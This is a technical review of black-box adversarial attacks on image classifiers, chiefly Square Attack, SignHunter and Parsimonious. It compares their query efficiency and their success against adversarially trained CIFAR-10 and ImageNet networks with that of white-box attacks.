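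In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) gave a reason to expect this. If the loss were linear within the box, its highest value would be at a corner. Real losses are only roughly linear, so the team also ran PGD to convergence on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. Most colour values ended up the full 8 brightness levels above or below the original, although PGD can stop anywhere in between. On 100 images, a search restricted to corners reached losses about as high as PGD's, or slightly higher.

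The allowed perturbations of a 32×32 colour image form a cube with $2^{3072}$ corners, one for each combination of signs, which is far too many to try. Search attacks therefore flip many signs at once, and they differ mainly in how they group the pixel values.

### SignHunter

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, flip signs in smaller and smaller groups. Their attack, SignHunter, treats the image as one long list of colour values and starts with an arbitrary sign for each:

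1. Flip every sign, query the model, and undo the flip if the loss fell.
2. Do the same with the first half of the list, then with the second half.
3. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values.

A full pass over 3,072 values takes 8,191 flips. Testing the values one by one would take only 3,073 queries, but flipping large groups makes faster progress at the start. If the loss is nearly linear, flipping a group raises it whenever the wrong signs in the group outweigh the right ones, with each sign weighted by the size of its gradient entry. One query can therefore correct hundreds of signs. Ideally, if all the entries are equally large and the first guess is entirely right on one half of the list and entirely wrong on the other, three queries recover every sign.

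Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a full pass does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. The proof assumes that differences in loss measure the slope accurately. FGSM is weaker than PGD, so SignHunter starts another pass from the point it has reached. Some later trial images then lie away from the corners, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suspected that this caused the dips in loss they saw on MNIST.

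Many attacks succeed long before the first pass ends. SignHunter fooled an undefended MNIST network on all 1,000 test images with an average of 12 queries. One reason is that SignHunter moves the pixel values by the full ε, so every query tests a possible adversarial example. NES, by contrast, spends most of its queries on small probes around the current image.

SignHunter is less well suited to l2 budgets because it changes every colour value by the same amount, so it cannot concentrate the budget on a few important pixels. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, each value can move by only about 2.3 brightness levels.

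### The Parsimonious attack

Moon and colleagues group neighbouring pixels and choose which groups to flip by measuring the benefit of each. Their Parsimonious attack starts with every value at −ε. On a 32×32 image, it divides each colour channel into 64 blocks of 4×4 pixels, which gives 192 blocks in all. It then works in stages:

1. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block switched to +ε, make the best switch, and repeat until no switch helps.
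2. Try switching the chosen blocks back to −ε, and keep the changes that raise the loss.
3. Split every block into four and repeat with the smaller blocks.

After each switch, the attack ranks the blocks by their old measurements and remeasures only the top one, because remeasuring every block would take too many queries. If that block still ranks first, the attack switches it. The attack also handles the blocks in batches of 64 so that it can start making changes sooner.

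This shortcut is certain to find the best block only if the benefit of a switch never grows as other blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Losses do not always have this property. Moon and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which the first switch raises the loss by 0.57 and an identical second switch raises it by 1.43. Their guarantee of solution quality weakens as the loss departs from submodularity. The attack still succeeded on 98.5% of images against undefended Inception-v3, with ε at 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. It used 722 queries on average, while the bandit attack succeeded on 94.9% with an average of 1,030.

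### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) places its squares at random instead of using the fixed grid and the systematic order. Like NATTACK, it tries to lower the margin by which the correct class outscores the strongest wrong class. It stops once the margin is negative, because the model has then misclassified the image.

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe it draws a random sign for red, green and blue separately, so one stripe might have more red, less green and more blue. Each iteration then does the following:

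1. Take the current width of the square from a schedule.
2. Choose a position at random from all those where the square fits inside the image.
3. Draw one random sign per colour channel, and add +2ε or −2ε to all of that channel's values in the square.
4. Clip the result to the budget and to the valid range of colours.
5. Query the model, keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.

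Adding 2ε and then clipping sets a value to +ε whether it was at +ε or −ε before. A new square therefore overwrites the pattern beneath it, and the perturbation stays at a corner of the box except where the valid colour range limits it.

The schedule's only setting is the starting value of $p$, the fraction of the image's pixels that a square covers. For an image $w$ pixels wide, the square's width is the whole number nearest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$. In a run of 10,000 queries, $p$ halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. For other query budgets, these points scale in proportion.

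AutoAttack uses a different schedule, as Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out. It starts with p = 0.8 and stops after 5,000 queries, but it keeps the halving points of a 10,000-query run. On a 32×32 image, the formula gives these widths in pixels:

| Iterations | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | AutoAttack, p = 0.8 |
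|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 7 | 18 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 51–200 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 201–1,000 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 (stops at 5,000) |
| 6,001–8,000 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 8,001–10,000 | 1 | 1 | – |

AutoAttack's squares are still four pixels wide when its queries run out, so it never makes the finest adjustments.

Suppose a run with p = 0.05 starts from an image with a margin of 4.0, and the stripes reduce it to 3.1 (both margins are invented). The first square is 7 pixels wide and has 26 × 26 possible positions and eight combinations of signs, which gives 5,408 options. Say it lands on rows 10 to 16 and columns 4 to 10, with plus for red, minus for green and plus for blue. With a budget of 8/255, the square sets its 49 red values 8 levels above the original, its green values 8 below and its blue values 8 above. The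 stripes had already given about half of these 147 values the same sign.

The margin falls to 2.9, so the attack keeps the square. A second square near the bottom edge raises the margin to 3.0, so the attack removes it. A third square replaces the first one's signs where they overlap and lowers the margin to 2.6. After ten iterations the width drops to 5 pixels. The attack continues until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

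In the l2 version, all pixels share one budget. The attack starts with a 5×5 grid of tiles and repeatedly picks two square windows at random. It erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed budget for a stronger perturbation in the other. The added pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, because effective l2 perturbations tend to concentrate on small areas. The total l2 change stays at ε except when clipping to valid colours reduces it, and the next update can use the budget that clipping freed.

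### Why squares and single signs work

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under a filter. An attacker who does not know the weights has the most room to shift an output when they can change every pixel under the filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square fully contains the most filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square contains 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 strip 10 and a 2×18 strip none.

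The proof covers only the first layer, so it does not explain why the network's final decision changes. Square perturbations also worked on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and took 48 to 86 queries on average.

Using a single sign per colour channel helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Suppose all 49 gradient entries in a 7×7 square have the same sign and a size of 1. Moving all 49 values the same way changes the loss by 49 units for each unit of movement. With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is about 7 units. A single-sign square has an even chance of moving the loss the wrong way, but the attack then undoes the change and has used only one query.

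Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an undefended ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, an l∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries:

| Changed area | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per colour value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per colour value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
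| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels made the largest difference, reducing the mean from 401 to 153 queries. Using one sign per channel then reduced it to 73. The choice of shape mattered less, since squares needed 73 queries and rectangles 93, so most of the benefit comes from changing a connected area. The stripes mainly help with easy images. Starting from them more than halved the median, and on VGG-16, another undefended network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

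All of these variants fooled ResNet-50 on every image, so the ablation compares only how quickly they succeed against an easily fooled model. It cannot show which variant would lower accuracy the most on a model that withstands some attacks until the queries run out.

### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. Let $g$ be the function the attack minimizes, and let $L$ now limit how fast its gradient can change. At each step the search draws a random update $\delta$, which averages to zero, and keeps it only if $g$ falls. With steps in proportion to $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, the first $T$ steps satisfy

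$$\min_{0 \le t \le T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma \tilde C \sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C L}{2}\right)$$

The constant $C$ limits the size of the updates, and $\tilde C$ sets a minimum for how well they align, on average, with any given direction. The search must therefore pass near a point where the gradient is zero, and four times as many queries roughly halve the bound on the smallest gradient it encounters.

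The result applies to squares in which every colour value gets its own random sign, the variant that needed 153 queries in the ablation. It does not cover the final attack, because single-sign squares do not satisfy the condition on $\tilde C$. For example, if the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard, its entries cancel inside every 2×2 square, so no such square can make progress to first order.

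The proof also omits the perturbation budget, so the search can move anywhere, and it assumes a smooth network, which excludes the common piecewise linear ones. The search steps in the proof shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, whereas the attack's smallest possible move changes a pixel by 2ε. As with other gradient-free methods, reaching a point with a small gradient does not guarantee that the attack fools the model.

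### Learning where to search

Square's schedule is the same for every image, regardless of how the search is going. In Meta Square Attack, Yatsura and colleagues use two small neural networks to adapt the search as it runs. One sets the width of the next square based on the number of queries so far and the share of recent squares that helped. The other sets the probability of each of the eight sign combinations based on how often each has recently succeeded.

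They trained both networks using the gradients of a single adversarially trained ResNet-18, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with runs of 1,000 queries. Training through a whole run would have given very noisy gradients, so they rewarded the networks only for each square's immediate effect on the loss. After training, the two networks stay fixed and the attack only queries its target. The attacker needs a model of their own to train the networks, but takes from it only rules for choosing the squares' widths and signs.

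The learned rules also worked on 16 other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Meta Square lowered robust accuracy by more than the better of the original and AutoAttack schedules, by an average of 4.3 percentage points at 500 queries, 3.9 at 1,000 and 1.6 at 2,500. At 5,000 queries the gain was only 0.4 points, and on one model the original schedule did slightly better. Learning thus speeds up the search much more than it improves the final result, at least under l∞. Under l2, the gain at 5,000 queries was still 1.7 and 1.8 points on two models.

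The learned rules shrink the squares more slowly when many recent changes have succeeded. Against one robust model, the attack also chose to brighten all three channels together about 18% of the time and to darken them together about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% each for random choice.

In the same experiments, Square's original schedule with p = 0.3 reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack's schedule on all 16 models at 5,000 queries, by 1.7 points on average. The 8.8-point gap on the Mądry network comes from AutoAttack's version of Square, so the original schedule might well have narrowed it.

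Other attacks learn from the image under attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) fits a distribution of perturbations to each image, as NATTACK does, but makes more use of each query. The attack, RIBA, stores every perturbation it has tried along with the target model's result. It trains a tiny network, the critic, on these records to predict how well a perturbation will work, then adjusts the distribution by following the critic's gradient. Between two queries, it updates the critic 40 times and the distribution 120 times.

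On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, RIBA and Square both succeeded on every image, with a median of 50 queries for RIBA and 67 for Square. On an undefended Inception-v3, Square needed fewer queries on typical images, with a median of 31 compared with 66 for RIBA. RIBA needed fewer on the hardest 5% of images for each attack, averaging 2,069 queries compared with 2,779 for Square. The result on hard images may matter more for robust models, because hard images are common on them.

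*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but optimizes the positions and widths of many of them together. Square remains a standard baseline for general-purpose methods. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square succeeded on all the selected MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The paper's new method found smaller perturbations but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square uses the whole perturbation budget by design, and smaller perturbations are no advantage when the budget is fixed.

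### Robust models and transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues developed Square's ImageNet settings on undefended convolutional networks, where the size of the first square hardly matters. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries at every initial size they tried, from p = 0.0125 to 0.4. The size matters more on adversarially trained networks. Yatsura and colleagues attacked a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. After 500 queries, the original schedule with the recommended p = 0.05 left 59.8% accuracy, while AutoAttack's schedule, which uses much larger squares, left 54.6%. By 5,000 queries the difference had shrunk to half a percentage point. Settings developed on undefended models are therefore a poor choice against robust models when the attacker has few queries.

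The ranking of the attacks also differs between undefended and robust models. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) compared search attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of them robust, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted every misclassified image as a success, including those the model got wrong before the attack. After 1,000 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, Square reached 84.6% and Parsimonious 72.0%. Parsimonious was ahead on most of the robust models, but by at most about one percentage point. With only 100 queries, SignHunter beat both on the robust models. Each attack used the settings from its own paper, so retuning might change the order.

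The superpixel attack replaces squares with superpixels, connected groups of pixels of similar colour. It flips the sign of one superpixel in one colour channel at a time, using smaller superpixels as the search proceeds. After 1,000 queries, it beat the best earlier attack by 2.1 points on average. Squares are therefore a good general choice, but fitting the areas to the image works somewhat better.

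Vision transformers cut the image into fixed patches, so the argument about sliding filters does not directly apply to them. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square's striped start works poorly on these models. Square needed a median of 102 queries on ViT-B/16, an undefended transformer, compared with 31 on Inception-v3. RIBA's median on ViT-B/16 was 79. But Square still succeeded on 99.9% of images and needed fewer queries than RIBA on average, 204 against 311. Krone and colleagues did not test Square on the transformer with a different start, so the stripes are only a plausible cause of the higher median.

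Search attacks seem to rank in the same order on robust transformers as on other robust models. In the comparison by Oe and colleagues, Square reached 36.5% on the robust transformer XCiT-S12 after 1,000 queries, Parsimonious 37.4% and the superpixel attack 39.7%. On a robust ResNet-50, they reached 46.7%, 47.0% and 50.2%. None of the three uses the transformer's patches, but *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a label-only attack that does, by concentrating its changes on individual patches.

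## How close do score-based attacks come on adversarially trained image classifiers?

With 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack removes about three quarters as much accuracy as the best white-box attack from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under l∞. Under l2, or on the larger images of ImageNet, it removes half as much or less. These figures come from Croce and Hein's per-attack results on 49 models. Other query-only attacks have come closer to PGD on CIFAR-10, usually with more queries, though one of those results is hard to reconcile with Square's.

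### Square against the strongest white-box attack

Some of the 49 models had little real robustness, so the table below includes only the 24 for which AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than ten points from the originally reported figure and the two APGD attacks (on cross-entropy and on targeted DLR) agreed to within five points. A large disagreement between the APGD attacks suggests gradient masking. Square's result has almost no effect on either condition, so the selection should not favour small or large gaps. The table omits MNIST because Square did at least as well as every white-box attack there.

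Each row is named after the first author of the paper that introduced the model. The white-box column gives results for APGD on the targeted DLR loss, the strongest single white-box attack on all 24 models. The CIFAR figures cover all 10,000 test images and the ImageNet figures cover 1,000.

| Data and budget | Model | Clean (%) | White-box (%) | Square (%) | Gap (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
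| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | Carmon | 89.69 | 59.54 | 66.63 | 7.1 | 76% |
| | Alayrac | 86.46 | 56.27 | 66.37 | 10.1 | 67% |
| | Hendrycks | 87.11 | 54.94 | 61.99 | 7.1 | 78% |
| | Rice | 85.34 | 53.43 | 61.37 | 7.9 | 75% |
| | Zhang (TRADES), ε = 0.031 | 84.92 | 53.10 | 59.43 | 6.3 | 80% |
| | Qin | 86.28 | 52.85 | 60.01 | 7.2 | 79% |
| | Engstrom | 87.03 | 49.32 | 58.12 | 8.8 | 77% |
| | Kumari | 87.80 | 49.15 | 58.20 | 9.1 | 77% |
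| | Mao | 86.21 | 47.44 | 56.98 | 9.5 | 75% |
| | Zhang (YOPO) | 87.20 | 44.85 | 55.08 | 10.2 | 76% |
| | Mądry | 87.14 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 8.8 | 79% |
| | Wong | 83.34 | 43.22 | 53.32 | 10.1 | 75% |
| | Shafahi | 86.11 | 41.64 | 51.95 | 10.3 | 77% |
| | Moosavi-Dezfooli (a) | 83.11 | 38.50 | 47.69 | 9.2 | 79% |
| | Jang | 78.91 | 34.96 | 44.33 | 9.4 | 79% |
| | Moosavi-Dezfooli (b) | 80.41 | 33.70 | 43.46 | 9.8 | 79% |
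| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | Hendrycks | 59.23 | 28.48 | 34.26 | 5.8 | 81% |
| | Rice | 53.83 | 18.98 | 23.57 | 4.6 | 87% |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | Engstrom | 63.4 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | Augustin | 91.08 | 72.91 | 83.10 | 10.2 | 44% |
| | Engstrom | 90.83 | 69.24 | 80.92 | 11.7 | 46% |
| | Rice | 88.67 | 67.68 | 79.01 | 11.3 | 46% |
| | Ding | 88.02 | 66.09 | 76.99 | 10.9 | 50% |
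| ImageNet, l2, 3 | Engstrom | 55.3 | 28.3 | 46.6 | 18.3 | 32% |

Across the 16 CIFAR-10 models under l∞, the gap averages 8.8 points and the recovered share averages 77%. The gap tends to be wider on the less robust models, where there is more accuracy to remove, but the share stays between 75% and 80% on 15 of the 16, even though their white-box accuracy ranges from 33.7% to 59.5%.

The exception is the Alayrac model, at 67%. Square leaves it with almost the same accuracy as the Carmon model, 66.4% against 66.6%, so an evaluator who could only send queries would judge them equally robust. Under the white-box attack, their accuracies differ by more than three points. The two APGD attacks' results also differed by 3.9 points on the Alayrac model, more than on any of the other 15 models, so its loss may be unusually hard to search by any method. Square otherwise ranks the models in nearly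 the same order as the white-box attack.

Three of the 16 models were trained by penalising curvature in the loss around each training image, instead of on PGD examples, so they are not adversarially trained in the usual sense. One came from Qin's group and two from Moosavi-Dezfooli's group. The recovered share is 79% for all three, within the range of the other models.

Part of the gap comes from AutoAttack's schedule for Square. If the original schedule gained 1.7 points here, as it did in the tests by Yatsura and colleagues, the average gap would fall to about 7 points and the recovered share would rise to about 81%.

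On CIFAR-100, Square comes even closer, with shares of 81% and 87%. This may be because a network with 100 classes has more wrong answers close to the right one, which gives an untargeted search more ways to succeed, but two models are too few to test this.

### Image size and norm

Engstrom's group trained one network for each combination of dataset and norm, which gives the cleanest view of both effects:

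| | l∞ | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77% recovered, gap 8.8 points | 46% recovered, gap 11.7 points |
| ImageNet | 46% recovered, gap 19.1 points | 32% recovered, gap 18.3 points |

The gap in points shows little of the norm's effect. On CIFAR-10, the gap is only about three points wider under l2, but the l2 budget is small enough that even the white-box attack removes only 21.6 points of accuracy, while Square removes 9.9 points. On ImageNet, the gap is slightly narrower under l2, but Square achieves a smaller share of the white-box attack's reduction in accuracy.

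The ImageNet images have 49 times as many colour values as the CIFAR-10 images, there are 1,000 classes instead of 10, and the l∞ perturbation budget is half as large. The query limit stays at 5,000, so Square has about 1.6 queries per colour value on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet.

The number of classes probably doesn't explain the ImageNet gap, because the gap shrinks from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The white-box attack targets nine wrong classes in turn, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but only the nine highest-scoring of 999 on ImageNet, so targeting more classes might lower ImageNet accuracy further and widen the measured gap. Sampling error on 1,000 images is also far too small to explain a gap of 19 points.

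The smaller perturbation budget could explain much of the gap. Moon and colleagues varied ε on a single undefended ImageNet network and kept the query limit at 10,000. PGD succeeded on at least 99.5% of images at every ε, while the success rate of their Parsimonious attack fell from 98.5% at ε = 0.05 to 95.9% at 0.03 and 81.3% at 0.01. The gap between the two attacks grew from 1.4 to 18.2 points on the same network and image size.

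To see why, suppose a query-only attack always reduces the correct class's margin by 70% as much as a white-box attack does. When the perturbation budget is large, that is enough to fool the network on almost every image, but when it is small, many images need a larger reduction that only the white-box attack achieves. The ImageNet budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, is in the range where Moon and colleagues saw the difference emerge, although an adversarially trained network may not respond to ε in the same way.

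The l2 results help to separate the effect of image size from that of the budget. Spread evenly over all colour values, the l2 budget allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet. Square's recovered share still falls from 46% on CIFAR-10 to 32% on ImageNet, which suggests that larger images make the search harder even when the budget per value barely changes. Under l∞, where the budget also halves, the share falls proportionally more, from 77% to 46%. This evidence is tentative because each figure comes from only one network.

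The effects of larger images and too few queries are harder to separate, because Croce and Hein used the same query limit for all image sizes. In AutoAttack's schedule, the squares on a 224×224 image are still 25 pixels wide when the queries run out, so the attack never adjusts fine detail. Smaller squares alone do not solve this. The original schedule shrinks them to 3 pixels by the end of a 5,000-query run, but Yatsura and colleagues found the two schedules within half a point of each other at that limit on a robust ImageNet network. The attack also needs enough queries to try fine changes in many places on a large image. Running Square for 250,000 queries on ImageNet would restore the CIFAR-10 ratio of queries to colour values and show how much of the gap is due to the limit.

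The effect of the norm is easier to isolate, because the CIFAR-10 models share a dataset, image size and query limit, and Engstrom's and Rice's groups each trained a model for each norm. The recovered share falls from 77% under l∞ to 46% under l2 for Engstrom's models, and from 75% to 46% for Rice's. The white-box attack also does less damage with the l2 budget, but this is probably not the main reason for the fall, since white-box damage varies from 30 to 47 points among the l∞ models with no clear effect on the share.

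A more likely reason is that the l2 limit applies to all the colour values jointly. Under l∞, as Andriushchenko and colleagues explain, an attack can change each value independently. Under l2, Square has to erase the perturbation in one window to make a stronger one elsewhere, and it can reject a useful new pattern because the erased one was useful too. The best small l2 step also changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so an attacker needs the relative sizes of the gradient entries as well as their signs. Square's fixed two-peaked pattern only roughly imitates them.

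Square's search is also further from finished after 5,000 queries under l2 than under l∞. On two l2 models, the learned search rules of Yatsura and colleagues still improved on Square by almost two points at that limit, several times their average improvement under l∞.

### Parsimonious against PGD

Moon and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had released for a public challenge. They drew 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly, limited perturbations to 8 brightness levels, and allowed 20,000 queries. The white-box reference was PGD with 20 steps of 2 levels each.

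| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Share of PGD's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (white-box) | 47.2% | – | – | – |
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 63% |
| Bandit | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 82% |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 102% |

Every image was classified correctly before the attack, so the last column equals the recovered share. Parsimonious beat PGD by 0.8 points, which is about half the standard error of either success rate. PGD with 20 steps is also an easy baseline to match. If this is the network that Croce and Hein attacked, their best white-box attack would succeed on about 49.2% of such images, and Parsimonious would recover about 98% of that.

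The two gradient estimators did much worse with the same limit, even though Moon and colleagues tuned the estimators' settings by grid search and had almost nothing to tune in their own attack. The estimators also needed more queries. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 2,872 queries, compared with 520 for the bandit attack and 247 for Parsimonious.

Parsimonious had four times Square's query limit, which may be enough to explain why it came so much closer. Its successful runs averaged 1,261 queries, so at most a quarter of them could have taken more than 5,000. Stopping it at 5,000 queries would therefore have left robust accuracy between about 45% and 56%, again assuming the same network. Square's 53.1% is within that range.

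Some evidence suggests that systematic searches work better than random searches against adversarially trained networks. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, compared five query-only attacks on ResNet-50 networks, with limits of 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. Square had the highest success rate on ordinary networks, but Parsimonious overtook it on adversarially trained ones. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) adds a little support. It tested evolution strategies on a separate adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 20,000 queries, and found Parsimonious slightly ahead of its own best method. PGD succeeded on up to 36% of images on that network.

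### The SignHunter result

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly entered SignHunter in the same CIFAR-10 challenge, in which the organisers published one network and contestants tried to fool another that was kept secret. SignHunter lowered the secret network's accuracy to 47.16% on all 10,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels and using at most 5,000 queries. The best earlier entry had lowered it to 63.39% by computing PGD perturbations on the public network and applying them to the secret one without querying it.

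Successful runs took 569 queries on average, but this figure excludes the images on which the attack used all 5,000 queries and failed. If the secret network initially classified about 87% of images correctly, as the Mądry network in the table does, SignHunter used an average of about 3,000 queries on each of those images.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly quote white-box results of 45.71% for PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts, and 44.71% for the strongest attack known in February 2019. If those figures are for the same network, the gap is 2.5 points and the recovered share is about 94%. For Square on the Mądry network, the gap is 8.8 points and the recovered share is 79%.

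Accuracy was about six points lower under SignHunter than under Square, which is surprising because both tests used the full test set, the same budget and the same query limit. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about half a point. The attacks may have been tested on different networks, since the challenge had two. But the two networks' white-box accuracies are within a point of each other, so a large difference in robustness is unlikely if Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's white-box figures are for the secret network.

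AutoAttack's schedule could account for perhaps 1.7 of the six points. The attacks also have different objectives, since SignHunter raises the cross-entropy and Square lowers the margin. The advantage that Ughi and colleagues observed for systematic search would also favor SignHunter. On robust ImageNet models, though, Oe and colleagues found Parsimonious at most about a point ahead of Square after 1,000 queries, and on the MNIST challenge SignHunter did worse than Square. About four points therefore remain unexplained. Running both attacks on the same weights would settle whether Square is unusually weak on this kind of network or the SignHunter figure is too low.

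### SPSA with more samples

SPSA gives the most direct evidence of how extra queries affect an attack, because Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) ran it on a single network with four sample sizes. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and attacked it with 100 iterations of SPSA at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 86.91%, and 100-step PGD lowered this to 49.40%. The query limits below assume two queries per sample, as in the version Uesato and colleagues described, and the attack stops early when it succeeds.

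| Samples per step | Query limit per image | Robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51,200 | 60.67% | 11.3 | 70% |
| 512 | 102,400 | 58.10% | 8.7 | 77% |
| 1,024 | 204,800 | 55.82% | 6.4 | 83% |
| 2,048 | 409,600 | 54.37% | 5.0 | 87% |

Each doubling of the samples narrowed the gap, by 2.6, 2.3 and then 1.5 points. The gains were shrinking but had not stopped, so SPSA can get closer than the last row shows. The 5.0-point gap in that row is close to the four points that Uesato and colleagues found.

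SPSA needed a limit of about 100,000 queries to recover 77%, the share Square typically recovers with 5,000. Even this comparison favors SPSA, because its share is measured against ordinary PGD and Square's against the stronger targeted APGD. Dong and colleagues also reported a robust accuracy of 48.26% when they counted an image as robust only if it survived all their white-box attacks. Measured against that figure, SPSA's best recovered share drops from 87% to 84%.

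By the cosine formula for random directions, one estimate from 256 samples has a cosine of about 0.28 with the true gradient of a 32×32 image, and one from 2,048 samples has a cosine of 0.63. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the run, the average of 100 estimates from 256 samples each would have a cosine of about 0.94, and the smallest setting should have done nearly as well as PGD, but it fell 11 points short. Either the gradient turns as the image moves, or the early estimates have little influence on the final perturbation. The second explanation is plausible because Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, about a third of the budget, so a few late steps could undo much of the earlier progress.

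### Newer models

All the image classifiers in these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and more robust ones have since appeared. RobustBench's scores cannot be used to add the newer classifiers to the table, because the leaderboard runs Square only on images on which the white-box attacks fail. An evaluator would have to rerun Square on the full test set to measure the gap between it and the white-box attacks.

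In a more recent comparison on video, *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) adversarially trained a model that scores each short stretch of surveillance footage for how abnormal it looks. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. The attacker tries to raise the scores of normal frames and lower those of abnormal ones, within an l∞ budget of 0.5/255.

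The table gives the AUROC over all test videos in three datasets. PGD ran for 1,000 steps. A³ is a later white-box attack that learns good starting directions from its earlier successes.

| Dataset | No attack | NES | Bandit | PGD | A³ | Bandit's share of A³'s damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 85.1% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 14% |
| UCF-Crime | 80.2% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 71.5% | 10% |
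| MSAD | 78.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 76.2% | 73.6% | 19% |

The query-only attacks barely affected the detector. On UCF-Crime, the bandit attack did 60% as much damage as PGD but only 10% as much as A³, so the choice of reference matters a great deal. On the abnormal videos alone, where the detector has to find the right moment within a video, the bandit attack did 8% to 30% as much damage as A³.

These low shares fit the pattern on still images. The model processes video in chunks of 16 frames, and at 224×224 pixels a chunk has about 2.4 million colour values, 16 times as many as an ImageNet image. The budget is a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Parsimonious also far outperformed NES and the bandit attack on the Mądry network with the same number of queries. A search that changes whole blocks of pixels across several frames might do considerably better on video than NES or the bandit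 attack.

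## Does adversarial training narrow the gap or widen it?

In every test that runs the same query-only attack on both an adversarially trained model and an undefended one, the attack achieves a smaller fraction of the white-box attack's accuracy reduction on the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training tends to narrow the percentage-point gap between the two attacks when the attacker has few queries and widen it when the attacker has many, because an undefended model has far more accuracy to lose and loses it quickly.

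### Undefended models

With a generous perturbation budget and enough queries, query-only attacks nearly match white-box attacks on undefended models. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square on three ImageNet networks with up to 10,000 queries per image:

| Network | Failures, l∞ budget 0.05 | Mean queries | Failures, l2 budget 5 | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 7.1% | 1,100 |
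| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 0.7% | 616 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 0.8% | 377 |

PGD also fools networks like these on almost every image, so the l∞ gap is a fraction of a percentage point. Other attacks came close too, with SignHunter failing on at most 1.0% of images under l∞ and the bandit attack on at most 3.4%. But on the adversarially trained Mądry network, the recovered share ranged from 63% for NES to about 100% for Parsimonious. Undefended models are too easy to fool for results on them to separate strong query-only attacks from mediocre ones.

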